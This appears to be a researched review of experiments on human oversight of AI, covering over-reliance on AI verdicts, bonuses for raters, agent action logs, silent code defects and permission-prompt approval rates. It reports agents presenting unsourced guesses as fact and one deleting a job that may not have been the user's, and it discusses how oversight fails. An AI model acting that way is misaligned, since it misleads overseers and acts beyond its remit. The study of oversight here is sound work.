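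Only the version with search results and quotations clearly improved raters' accuracy. Raters who saw it were right 73.3% of the time on the 280 difficult sentences, versus 67.3% without help (p = 0.023). Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate, and neither differed significantly from no help. One caption in the paper gives the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but the paper's breakdown by whether the AI checker was right supports 67.3%.

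The breakdown also shows why adding a verdict didn't help. The last figure in the table is approximate and follows from the other two in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI checker right | AI checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.4% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

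Raters who saw the AI checker's reasoning and verdicts did very well when it was right and very badly when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, or accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, as opposed to under-reliance, or rejecting the output when it is right. Raters who saw only quotations gained less from the AI checker when it was right, but its mistakes did not hurt their performance.

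A quotation can still be useful when the AI checker has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because a rater can read the passage and notice, for example, that it concerns a different year. A verdict gives the rater only the conclusion. Showing the overall verdict by itself did not cause statistically significant over-reliance, but adding a confidence score did. The score was fairly accurate and often low on sentences the checker got wrong, so raters had good reason to be sceptical but apparently didn't make enough use of it.

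Jain and colleagues chose the 280 sentences because the AI checker was unsure about them, so its verdicts there were unusually poor, and the results are not a general case against showing verdicts. Some fuller versions did better than quotations on sentences where the checker was more confident. But where it is most confident, a company could accept its verdict without paying a rater. Raters are still needed for the sentences where the checker is unsure, and its verdicts are most likely to mislead them there.

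The benefit of quotations is also less certain than it looks. With nine kinds of help each compared with no help, there was up to a one in five chance that at least one would reach p = 0.023 by luck. Quotations did significantly better than the debate and a verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the other versions. Raters also took longer on each sentence when they had quotations, so part of the gain may have come from the extra time, which would cost a company that pays by the hour more money.

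### Practised raters

In a later round, raters from the same pool had more experience with this task and similar ones. Without any help, they were right 74.1% of the time on the difficult sentences. Practice had apparently raised accuracy about as much as the quotations had, though better raters may also have been more likely to return.

Quotations no longer significantly improved these raters' accuracy. The full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered it from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Misleading verdicts lower a practised rater's accuracy more because she would more often have reached the right answer herself.

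This makes another of the paper's results harder to interpret. When raters with quotations decided the 280 sentences by majority and the AI checker decided the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, up from 89.3% with unassisted raters. But the unassisted ratings came from the first round of experiments, and the later experiment was open to people who had already taken part, so some of the two-point gain could come from practice. In the last round, the same arrangement was almost as accurate without quotations (90.3%) as with them (90.5%).

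A company with a settled team of experienced raters would probably gain little from this tool, but one that constantly recruits new raters might gain more, at least until they have learned the job.

### An hour's extra pay

Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right. Without help from the AI checker, these raters were right 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for those without a bonus. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30).

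The bonus may have improved judgement on harder sentences. Where the AI checker was wrong, unassisted raters were right 67.1% of the time with a bonus and 61.4% without one (p = 0.049). These sentences were harder for people too, so extra effort might make a difference on them. But the result only just reaches significance and is one of several comparisons. The averages also imply that accuracy fell by about one percentage point on the other sentences.

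Among raters who saw quotations, those with a bonus were right 72.4% of the time and those without 73.3%. Among raters who had the bonus, accuracy was 72.4% with quotations and 68.9% without (p = 0.35). Neither difference was significant. At least in groups of this size, quotations and a bonus together did no better than quotations alone.

The bonus also did not protect raters from misleading verdicts. Among raters with the same bonus, those who saw the AI checker's reasoning and verdicts did much worse than unassisted raters on cases the checker got wrong. In the paper's statistical model, this drop was slightly larger than among raters without a bonus.

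The groups with both help and a bonus worked a week later than the others, so differences between the weeks could have hidden some effect of the bonus. Timing can't explain the result for the unassisted bonus group, which worked at the same time as its comparison group. Raters in all the bonus groups worked more slowly, seemingly because of the money, but the extra time did little for their accuracy.

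The experiment's results moderately favour quotations over a bonus for inexperienced raters. Only the quotations had a statistically significant effect, but this doesn't establish that bonuses don't work. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the bonus's effect anywhere between a 3-point drop in accuracy and an 8-point gain. Accuracy was 73.3% with quotations and 68.9% with the bonus, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five if the two worked equally well.

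### When checking is worth the effort

A series of experiments with mazes found a much clearer effect of money. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people often accept wrong answers because checking them isn't worth the trouble. They propose that people weigh the effort and likely reward of doing a task themselves or checking the AI system's answer against those of just accepting it. If so, over-reliance should fall when checking becomes easier or mistakes have worse consequences. This differs from the view that people are biased towards trusting machines and will follow them almost regardless of circumstances.

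Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the system's path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, that path passed through a wall.

On small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On large mazes, which took much longer to solve alone, it reduced over-reliance. This fits the account, because following a coloured line saves little effort on a maze that a person can solve at a glance, but a lot on a 50-by-50 grid.

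The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by writing the path out as a list of moves, such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same information as the line, but people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the line, and about as many as with no explanation. When the researchers instead coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, people accepted no wrong suggestions. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may not be zero, but the difference from the written list is large.

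In the test of bonuses, 114 people worked on large mazes. Each earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they were paid 50 cents.

Vasconcelos and colleagues report this effect only as a statistical model coefficient of 0.93, with a plausible range from 0.41 to 1.46. The coefficients appear to be on the log-odds scale, which is usual for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, a person who accepted half of the wrong suggestions with a one-cent bonus would accept about 28% of them with a 50-cent bonus. In the same experiment, the highlighted path had a coefficient of 2.47, which would lower a rate of 50% to about 8%. Making mistakes easier to see therefore seems to have helped considerably more than multiplying the bonus by fifty.

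People also gave up money to have an easier explanation, much as parents in Brasilia did to keep their information about attendance. In a final experiment, participants repeatedly chose between a higher reward without an explanation and a lower reward with one. On medium-sized mazes, they valued a highlighted path at about two cents more per maze than a written one.

Mistakes in these experiments' explanations were easier to find than mistakes in real ones often are. A wrong path had to cross a wall, so anyone who followed it closely would find the mistake. The reasoning that Google DeepMind's raters read could be wrong without any such sign. For example, it could cite real websites but draw a conclusion that they didn't support. This difference probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the two sets of results on explanations. An explanation helps a checker when it makes errors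 easier to find, and reasoning that sounds equally convincing whether it is right or wrong doesn't make them easier to find.

### Why rational checkers accept bad answers

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express a similar account mathematically. A person can accept an AI system's answer, which is right with probability a, or solve the task alone and be right with probability h. A correct answer earns a reward g, a wrong one costs a penalty l, and solving the task takes effort worth e. Accepting is at least as good for the person if

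ag − (1 − a)l ≥ hg − (1 − h)l − e, which rearranges to a ≥ h − e/(g + l).

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and earns 6 pence for a correct answer, with no penalty for a wrong one. If the effort of solving a task is worth one penny to them, the accuracy threshold for accepting a system's answers is about 0.53. The person will then accept answers from a system that is right only 60% of the time, even if they know exactly how accurate it is. Raising the reward to 60 pence lifts the threshold to about 0.68, so the person will solve the task instead.

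This person isn't making a mistake from their own point of view, because the effort is a burden to them. It is a problem for the employer, who wants the more accurate answer and doesn't have to make the effort. A hospital patient or a defendant in court might care about accuracy more than either of them.

Instead of raising the reward for every correct answer, an employer can pay a bonus s only when the person solves the task alone and gets it right. The condition for accepting becomes

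a ≥ h + (sh − e)/(g + l).

The last term disappears when s = e/h, or about 1.4 pence in the example, and the person then accepts the AI system's answer exactly when it is at least as likely to be right as their own. A larger bonus causes the opposite problem, because the person will solve tasks that the AI system would do better. To set the right bonus, an employer therefore needs a good estimate of the effort involved, which they can't observe directly and which differs from person to person.

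Larger stakes also can't correct a false belief about the AI system's accuracy. As the stakes, g + l, grow, effort matters less, but the person still compares h with what they believe a to be. Someone who thinks a poor system is excellent will keep accepting its answers no matter how much depends on them. Showing this person evidence against a particular answer may help more than paying them.

### Paying people to solve the task themselves

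Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses for independent work in an experiment where 180 people from Prolific identified objects in distorted photographs. Each participant had five minutes for up to 30 photographs and saw an AI system's answer for each one, with a rough confidence level. They could accept the answer or move to a screen that didn't show it and choose from 16 categories.

The participants were split into three groups of 60. The first group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. The second earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence if they chose to solve the photograph themselves. The third also earned 3 pence for each correct answer, but their bonus for solving the photograph themselves was 6 pence when the AI system's confidence was below 50% and nothing otherwise. The maximum payment was £1.80 in every group, so the experiment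 tested how to divide the money rather than whether to spend more.

The researchers chose ten photographs on which the AI system usually did better than people, ten on which people did better, and ten on which the two did about equally well.

| Photographs | Accepted AI answer: no bonus | Fixed bonus | Confidence-based bonus | Correct: no bonus | Fixed bonus | Confidence-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
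| People better | 22% | 15% | 13% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| About equal | 49% | 18% | 32% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| AI better | 73% | 30% | 52% | 81% | 84% | 87% |

Both bonuses made people accept fewer AI answers, including many they should have accepted. Acceptance fell most on photographs where the AI system was better than people. On photographs where people were better, those without a bonus already accepted only 22% of the AI's answers, probably in part because they could see the AI's low confidence, so a bonus could do little to reduce over-reliance there.

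Overall accuracy was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the fixed bonus and 65.3% with the confidence-based one. Holstein and colleagues conclude that the fixed bonus harmed performance and the confidence-based one improved it. But their test statistics are far too large for groups of 60, probably because their weighting counted each person as many independent observations. Judging by the effect sizes and the number of people, a one-point difference in accuracy would appear by chance more than half the time.

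After the same correction, the rise from 50% to 57% on photographs where people were better has a p-value of roughly 0.17, so it is only suggestive. The falls in acceptance on photographs where the AI system was better remain clearly significant. On photographs where people were better, the fall remains significant for the confidence-based bonus (p of about 0.02) but not for the fixed one (about 0.14). The experiment is therefore good evidence that bonuses change how often people accept AI answers, but weak evidence that this makes the results more accurate.

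The confidence-based bonus also slowed people down, and they reported more mental effort. They got through 23.6 photographs on average, compared with 25.4 without a bonus and 26.9 with the fixed one. Multiplying by accuracy gives roughly 15 correct answers with the confidence-based bonus, 16 without a bonus and 17 with the fixed one. An employer who needed many photographs labelled quickly might prefer not to pay the confidence-based bonus.

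### Copying the answer and collecting the bonus

A participant could claim the bonus by choosing to solve a photograph and then entering the answer the AI system had just suggested. Without a bonus, people chose to solve and then gave the AI system's answer 17% of the time. The rate was 32% with the confidence-based bonus and 45% with the fixed one.

These figures probably overstate the amount of copying. Two honest observers often agree about an easy photograph, and people who solve more photographs have more opportunities to agree. However, some participants openly described what they were doing. One said they would choose to solve a photograph for the bonus even if the AI system was right.

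The table shows that on photographs where the AI system was better, people with bonuses accepted far fewer of its answers but were right slightly more often. Copying explains this result. If many of them were entering the system's answers by hand, they were relying on it about as much as before. The bonus had made the record of who solved what less accurate, as the penalties for absence had done to the record of nurses' exempt days in Rajasthan.

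The fixed bonus was probably too generous. Holstein and colleagues set it by assuming that a person takes 20 seconds to solve a photograph and so could solve 15 in five minutes. At 50% accuracy, this person would earn 45 pence, the same as someone who accepted all 30 AI answers. In practice, people with the fixed bonus accepted few answers and still completed 27 photographs, or one photograph every 11 seconds. Solving 27 at the assumed accuracy would earn them about 81 pence, so they had good reason to press "solve" whatever they thought of the AI system's answer.

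Paying the bonus only on low-confidence photographs reduces the opportunities for this. It also resembles Google DeepMind's arrangement, in which people judged only the sentences the AI checker was unsure about. Assigning the work directly avoids having to pay someone to choose it. Both methods fail if the AI system's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

A simpler way to prevent copying is to ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI system's. The employer would then know which answers were independent, but the person would have to do every task in full, including the many that the AI system got right.

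### Bonuses when the advice is usually wrong

None of these experiments shows what happens when people trust an AI system that is almost always wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* by asking participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI system whose answers were nearly all wrong.

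In three of their experiments, the researchers paid some people 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. One experiment reminded participants of these stakes before every question, and its 843 participants behaved as follows.

| | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice, no stakes | 28% | 32% |
| No AI advice, with stakes | 27% | 41% |
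| AI advice, no stakes | 11% | 2% |
| AI advice, with stakes | 16% | 8% |

Having money at stake made people somewhat more careful. Those with access to advice asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they gave more correct answers. But they still did much worse than people who had no advice and no money at stake. They lost about six cents per question on average, though they would have lost nothing by declining every time.

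The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically. Stakes raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, and the share of "I don't know" answers from 1% to 7%. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which incentives likewise failed to stop people from following an AI system's mistakes.

The cost-benefit account can explain these losses if people greatly overestimated the AI system. In an earlier experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, access to advice raised people's average confidence in their answers from 30 to 76 out of 100, even though they were right less often. Ten cents gives such people a reason to avoid mistakes, but they still don't know when they are about to make one.

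Taking the advice away worked far better than paying for accuracy, but this depended on choosing questions that the AI system would get wrong. An employer who removed a good system's answers would lose the correct ones too. The experiments are more useful as a warning against relying on bonuses when raters have no other way to tell that an answer is bad.

### Why the bonuses had different effects

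In these experiments, bonuses reduced over-reliance on AI in maze tasks, reduced reliance on both good and bad answers about photographs, and helped a little with film questions. Google DeepMind's bonus was the only one that did not reduce over-reliance on misleading output.

The amount of money is an unlikely explanation. Google DeepMind's raters could earn an extra hour's pay. In the maze experiment, people seem to have worked on eight mazes at the higher rate, so their maximum bonus would have been about US$4, equal to their base pay for 20 minutes. Both bonuses could roughly double a person's earnings, and 10 cents a question was much less than either.

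How people earned the money could matter more. Each correct maze earned another 50 cents, so any improvement raised a person's pay. Google DeepMind's raters gained nothing by scoring 75% instead of 60%, because the bonus began at 80%. They judged about 14 sentences an hour, and someone who is right 68% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting at least 80% of 14 sentences right. Improving to 74%, a gain as large as the one from quotations, would raise that chance to about 25%. On average, this would earn the rater only an extra eighth of an hour's pay.

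The real chances were probably better, because the raters also saw some easier sentences. But the threshold created another odd incentive, which was to judge a few sentences and stop. A person who is right 68% of the time has about a 38% chance of reaching 80% over six sentences, the minimum for the bonus.

Some bonuses are even harder to work towards. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an offer of £6 to people judging an AI assistant's answers, payable if another AI system became at least 10% more accurate on different questions by imitating their methods. Participants would have little idea which extra effort would earn them the money.

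Basic pay may also have affected the results. People paid a flat fee for solving mazes could finish sooner by accepting suggestions, without losing any basic pay, and the higher bonus had to outweigh that temptation. Google DeepMind's raters earned more by working longer and were told to put quality first, so they may already have been making most of the effort a bonus could encourage.

Effort also improves answers more on some tasks than on others. People can usually solve a maze if they spend long enough on it, but they can search the web for ten minutes and still misjudge a disputed claim. Earlier studies of paid online work, which Holstein and colleagues review, found that performance pay improves quality only when people can turn more effort into better work. The raters at Google DeepMind, who were slower but barely more accurate, fit this pattern. So do the people without AI advice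 in the film experiment above, who declined more often when money was at stake but did not give more correct answers.

The maze experiment may exaggerate the effect of bonuses because every participant experienced both rates, and one cent can seem hardly worth working for next to 50 cents. The experiment shows that a large bonus is better than a tiny one, but since nobody worked without a bonus, it doesn't show how much a large bonus would add to ordinary pay.

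Differences between the participants are a weaker explanation. The fact-checking, maze and photograph experiments all recruited people through Prolific, and all used screening or a comprehension test. Google DeepMind's raters became more skilled over time, but the researchers tested the bonus before the final round, which used practised raters. We therefore don't know whether more skilled people would respond better to money.

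A direct test would have raters judge the same sentences for either a threshold bonus or a small payment per correct judgement, with the same expected total. Other raters would get the quotations, with and without the payments. If payment per correct judgement worked where the threshold bonus hadn't, the bonus probably failed because of its design. If neither worked, a better explanation would be that raters find it hard to turn effort into correct judgements.

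Either bonus needs known answers for at least some of the sentences, which adds to its cost, whereas raters can use quotations on sentences that nobody has checked. Quotations also have limits, because a rater can read a few in a minute or two, but the log of an AI agent's actions can be much longer.

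## Action logs for people who supervise AI agents

An action log is a step-by-step record of what an AI agent did. The log of an agent that uses a web browser typically contains a plan, the agent's stated reasons, screenshots, summaries of groups of steps, and a line of text for each search, click or calculation. A person who does something else while the agent works can read the log afterwards to decide whether to accept the result.

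Suppose an office manager asks an agent which of two companies is cheaper for hiring a van on Saturday, with insurance for two drivers. The agent leaves this (invented) log:

| Step | Action | Agent's note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for local van hire | Companies A and B both have vans on Saturday |
| 2 | Open Company A's price page | Van £68, insurance £12 per driver |
| 3 | Open Company B's price page | Van £61 |
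| 4 | Look for Company B's insurance price | Not shown before booking, so use the standard £12 |
| 5 | Add up the costs | A: £68 + £24 = £92. B: £61 + £24 = £85 |
| 6 | Report the answer | Company B is cheaper, at £85 |

The sums are right and each step follows sensibly from the one before, but the "standard" £12 in step 4 is only Company A's price. If Company B charges more than £15.50 per driver, Company A is cheaper and the answer is wrong. To catch this, the manager has to notice that the figure has no source, see that it could change the answer, and find out what Company B charges.

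Real mistakes of this kind can do more damage. Anthropic describes a case, adapted from its internal incident log, in which a user told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job could have been someone else's.

The van log also has a weakness that the attendance cards in Mozambique did not. The agent writes most of the record of its own work, whereas in Mozambique a teacher reported on the child. The screenshots are more independent, but somebody has to compare them with the text.

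### What people missed in long logs

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well people find mistakes in such logs. They ran three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with AI agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system that operates a web browser. Microsoft developed it and employs most of the researchers.

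In the opening study, people ran three tasks at the same time and could watch the agent, read its log, correct its plan or take over the browser. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got wrong one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

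The aquarium mistakes were much like the one in the van log. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also treated the family as living outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed that, one of whom happened to be watching at the right moment.

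Some people found a problem that the agent still couldn't fix, so the ten wrong answers don't measure oversight alone. The question was also less clear than it looked, because the aquarium charges different prices on different days. The three people who spotted this each wanted a different calculation, based on the average, highest or weekend price.

Participants found the log long and repetitive. Many checked only the final answer, or looked further only if something in it seemed odd. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. In the one failed pizza order, the log listed three added items, and the participant read and believed this, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

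### Stating requirements and assumptions

A shorter log would be easier to read, but a summary can leave out the step that contains the mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary, all written by hand, with the full log available beside them. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A "citation" version explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what had to be true for the answer to be right and the assumptions the agent had made, without following the order of events.

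For the van, the requirements would include a Saturday booking and insurance for two drivers. The assumptions would include "Company B charges the same for insurance as Company A", which is much harder to overlook than the note in step 4.

Twelve participants, eight of whom had taken part before, each judged nine finished tasks, three with each summary. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

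| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 20 of 35 | 6.5 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 22 of 35 | 6.5 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 27 of 35 | 8.7 |

Each summary came with its own tasks, so some of these differences may only mean that some tasks were easier. The reasons people gave are more informative, because those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Flowcharts encourage this judgement because they show that the agent took sensible steps but not whether it carried them out properly, so a flowchart of the van search would look fine.

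The specification had a different drawback. Some people felt lost without a narrative of what the agent had done, and they went back to the full log more often than with the other summaries.

For the final study, the researchers therefore put the requirements and assumptions next to the full log and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if its status was unknown. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the agent's answers in each set were wrong. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per task and could use the web.

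| | Ordinary log | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer (seconds) | 271 | 230 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

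Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that accuracy rose slightly with the redesign, from 73% to 77%. They give only percentages, but the counts can be calculated from their averages and are less favorable to the redesign. People accepted more right answers but caught the same number of wrong ones as before.

They did catch them about 40 seconds faster, but with only 13 catches under each display, the plausible range for the time saved includes zero. The study is also too small to rule out a real effect on accuracy, which could range from a moderate loss to a large gain.

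The change in confidence matters more for oversight. With the ordinary log, people who accepted a wrong answer were on average much less sure than people who accepted a right one, so an employer could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the redesigned display the difference disappeared, so confidence would no longer have helped identify which approvals to recheck. This result is also uncertain, because it depends on 11 wrongly accepted answers under each display and the plausible range for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

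The links saved people from searching the log for evidence, which would explain why they worked faster. But the researchers ticked requirements according to the agent's own account, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the display repeated the mistake and added a green tick. That tick could raise confidence without improving accuracy, much like the verdicts that misled Google DeepMind's fact-checkers.

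People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as a calculation or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed mistakes elsewhere. Several worried that the agent had overlooked a better source, which a list of its actions cannot show. Because everyone could use the web, many redid the task themselves. This probably narrowed the difference between the two displays, and few people would do that every day.

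The list of assumptions still seems like a good idea, and participants in both of the later studies liked it. Its value depends on whether it includes the assumption that is wrong. People wrote these lists by hand, but a commercial product would need software to write them. If that software missed the insurance price in step 4, the manager would read the list and wrongly believe they had checked everything.

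### Code that passes its tests

Computer code is easier to check than van prices, because a supervisor can run it and see what happens. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough. The researchers asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code, and they controlled what the agent produced. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had a visible failure: it failed the automatic tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the stated requirements but passed the tests.

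One task was to add up each customer's charges and subtract refunds. The defective code ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task would not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants could also read the code, and they were told in the instructions that the automatic tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. (One task produced no usable data.) Visible failures were different, partly because the study's design did not let participants move on until the code passed the tests, so they could not overlook a visible failure as they could a silent one.

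Most people did not simply wave the code through. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened to the 43 defects that nobody fixed:

| What the participant did | Defects left unfixed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that would expose the defect | 5 |
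| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

A generic check is one that could apply to any program, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In more than half of the failures, the person stopped after generic checks. These people had made an effort that would have looked respectable in an activity log, but they had never asked what might be wrong with this particular code. People who did test a specific risk usually tested one that would expose the defect.

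Generic checks may do more harm than good if they make people feel that they have checked the code. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect (4.12 and 4.30 in the first three tasks). In one task, where the code wrongly merged back-to-back gym classes, only one of 12 participants fixed the defect, but the group's average confidence was 4.08.

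Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how sure they were. The average thoroughness rating was 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Some of this difference may be because finding a problem led people to judge their own checking more favourably. Those who fixed a defect also spent nearly twice as long on the task (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), but that includes the time spent on the repair.

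Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After three tasks, the researchers showed everyone how their code had performed. In the next three tasks, the share of silent defects that people fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of those checks were specific to the task, and people understood the results better. Everyone received this feedback, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice.

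A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive. Across all the tasks, people were no better at fixing silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

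People might do better at work than in the study, because some participants said the tasks felt unimportant, and they did not have to work with the code afterwards. But they might do worse, because two thirds of the agent's first attempts in the study were defective, and a supervisor who sees a defect once a week has less reason to stay suspicious.

### Which checks developers make at work

Interviews with professional developers suggest that many rely on the same checks that failed in these experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Nearly all used AI agents several times a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

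The supervisors did much of their oversight before the agent did anything. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions it must never take, divided large jobs into small ones and argued with it over its plan. After the agent finished, they reviewed the result. They rarely watched the action log while the agent was working, and most never set out to read its reasoning. When they did look, they usually did so briefly, or only after a sign of trouble such as an unusually long run.

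This was probably sensible because their tasks were small and quick, so little could go wrong before the review. Two developers also said that correcting an agent halfway through seldom worked and that it was better to stop and start again. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, and a developer who waits until the end has far more to review.

Developers relied on four shortcuts in their reviews. They treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had done good work, and passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. They skimmed the agent's summaries and changes for anything odd. When the code used a language or library they did not know, they tended to trust the agent because they had little basis for disagreeing with it. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

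The plan is a weak substitute for the log. A plan to "compare both companies' prices, including insurance for two drivers" is what the office manager wanted. The agent goes wrong only at step 4, when it finds that a price is missing. Passing tests are also weak evidence, because a silent defect is by definition one that the tests don't catch. Several developers acknowledged that their approach was only as good as the tests. One suggested that people should take full responsibility for the tests and then stop reading the code.

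The developers did not use these shortcuts everywhere. One approved every line of code that went into a larger system, because colleagues would base decisions on it. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would use later. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are "not lazy" but necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read. That seems a fair account of why people use them, but interviews can't show how many mistakes get through, and the developers may not know either.

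### What an approval rate can show

Companies that sell agents can count how often users approve permission prompts. Claude Code users approved 97% of them, up from the 93% that Anthropic had reported in March 2026.

The right approval rate depends on how many of the proposed commands are bad, so a rate this high doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose 10 commands in every 1,000 are harmful. A careful user might refuse those 10 and another 20 that are harmless but unwanted. A careless user might refuse 30 at random and would most likely approve all 10 harmful ones. Both users approve 97% of commands. If agents improve and propose fewer bad commands, the rate should rise even among users who read every command in full.

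The rate also leaves out commands that never produce a prompt. According to Anthropic, about 48% of active users of Claude Code on the command line in June 2026 had set up rules that let it run practically any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. People who use these settings are overseeing less than the rate implies.

The same users refused 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they evidently don't approve everything they are shown. Plans are easier to have an opinion about than permission prompts because they arrive less often, cover more of the work and are written in ordinary language. Still, users probably refused many of these plans because they wanted something different, not because they had spotted a mistake, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of oversight.

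Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, in which testers stopped fewer than one in seven, avoids these problems because the right answers were known. However, the testers were working in a practice environment and not on their own projects, so they lost nothing if they approved the deletion of a folder. But they were paid professionals who knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and low stakes alone do not easily explain why their catch rate fell as sessions went on.

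### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

So far, the supervisor's ability has stayed fixed while the log, the tests or the prompts changed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the supervisor's ability declines with use.

Their argument starts from the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When a machine does the routine work, people get less practice and lose track of what is going on, yet they still have to step in for the rare, difficult cases. Someone who oversees a coding agent writes less code, so over time they find it harder to judge the agent's code. They then rely more on signs such as fluent explanations and passing tests. Someone who learns a subject with an agent may never acquire the skill.

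Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Companies can use people's approvals to train and evaluate their agents. If tired supervisors approve any report that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals will favour agents that write such reports, and these agents are harder to oversee. A company could cause this unintentionally by treating approval as a sign that the work was good.

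There is good reason to believe that people pay less attention as routine approvals accumulate. The evidence that supervising agents weakens a person's underlying skill is mostly indirect. It comes from other kinds of automation, from self-reports, and from an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Testing the claim would require following supervisors for months, and none of the studies in this section did that. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction that Mitchell and colleagues do not claim to have observed.

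The best reply is that people will adapt. They learned how far to trust search engines, and they may learn where agents go wrong and check there. The developers who read every line of important code but skim prototypes already do something like this. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed nearly twice as many silent defects once they had seen the results of their first three tasks. Frequent users of agents were no worse at fixing these defects than occasional users, so there was no sign that using agents had damaged their judgement.

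Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while keeping track of a multi-step plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The first point is stronger, because people might adapt to new agents fairly quickly if they could see their mistakes.

People can adapt to an agent's mistakes only if they find out about them, and this condition is the main difficulty for the reply. The participants in the experiment improved after somebody told them which of their programs had failed. At work, a silent defect may not come to light for months, and the person who approved it may never hear about it. Frequent users in the experiment did about as well as the others, so ordinary experience had apparently not taught them what to look for.

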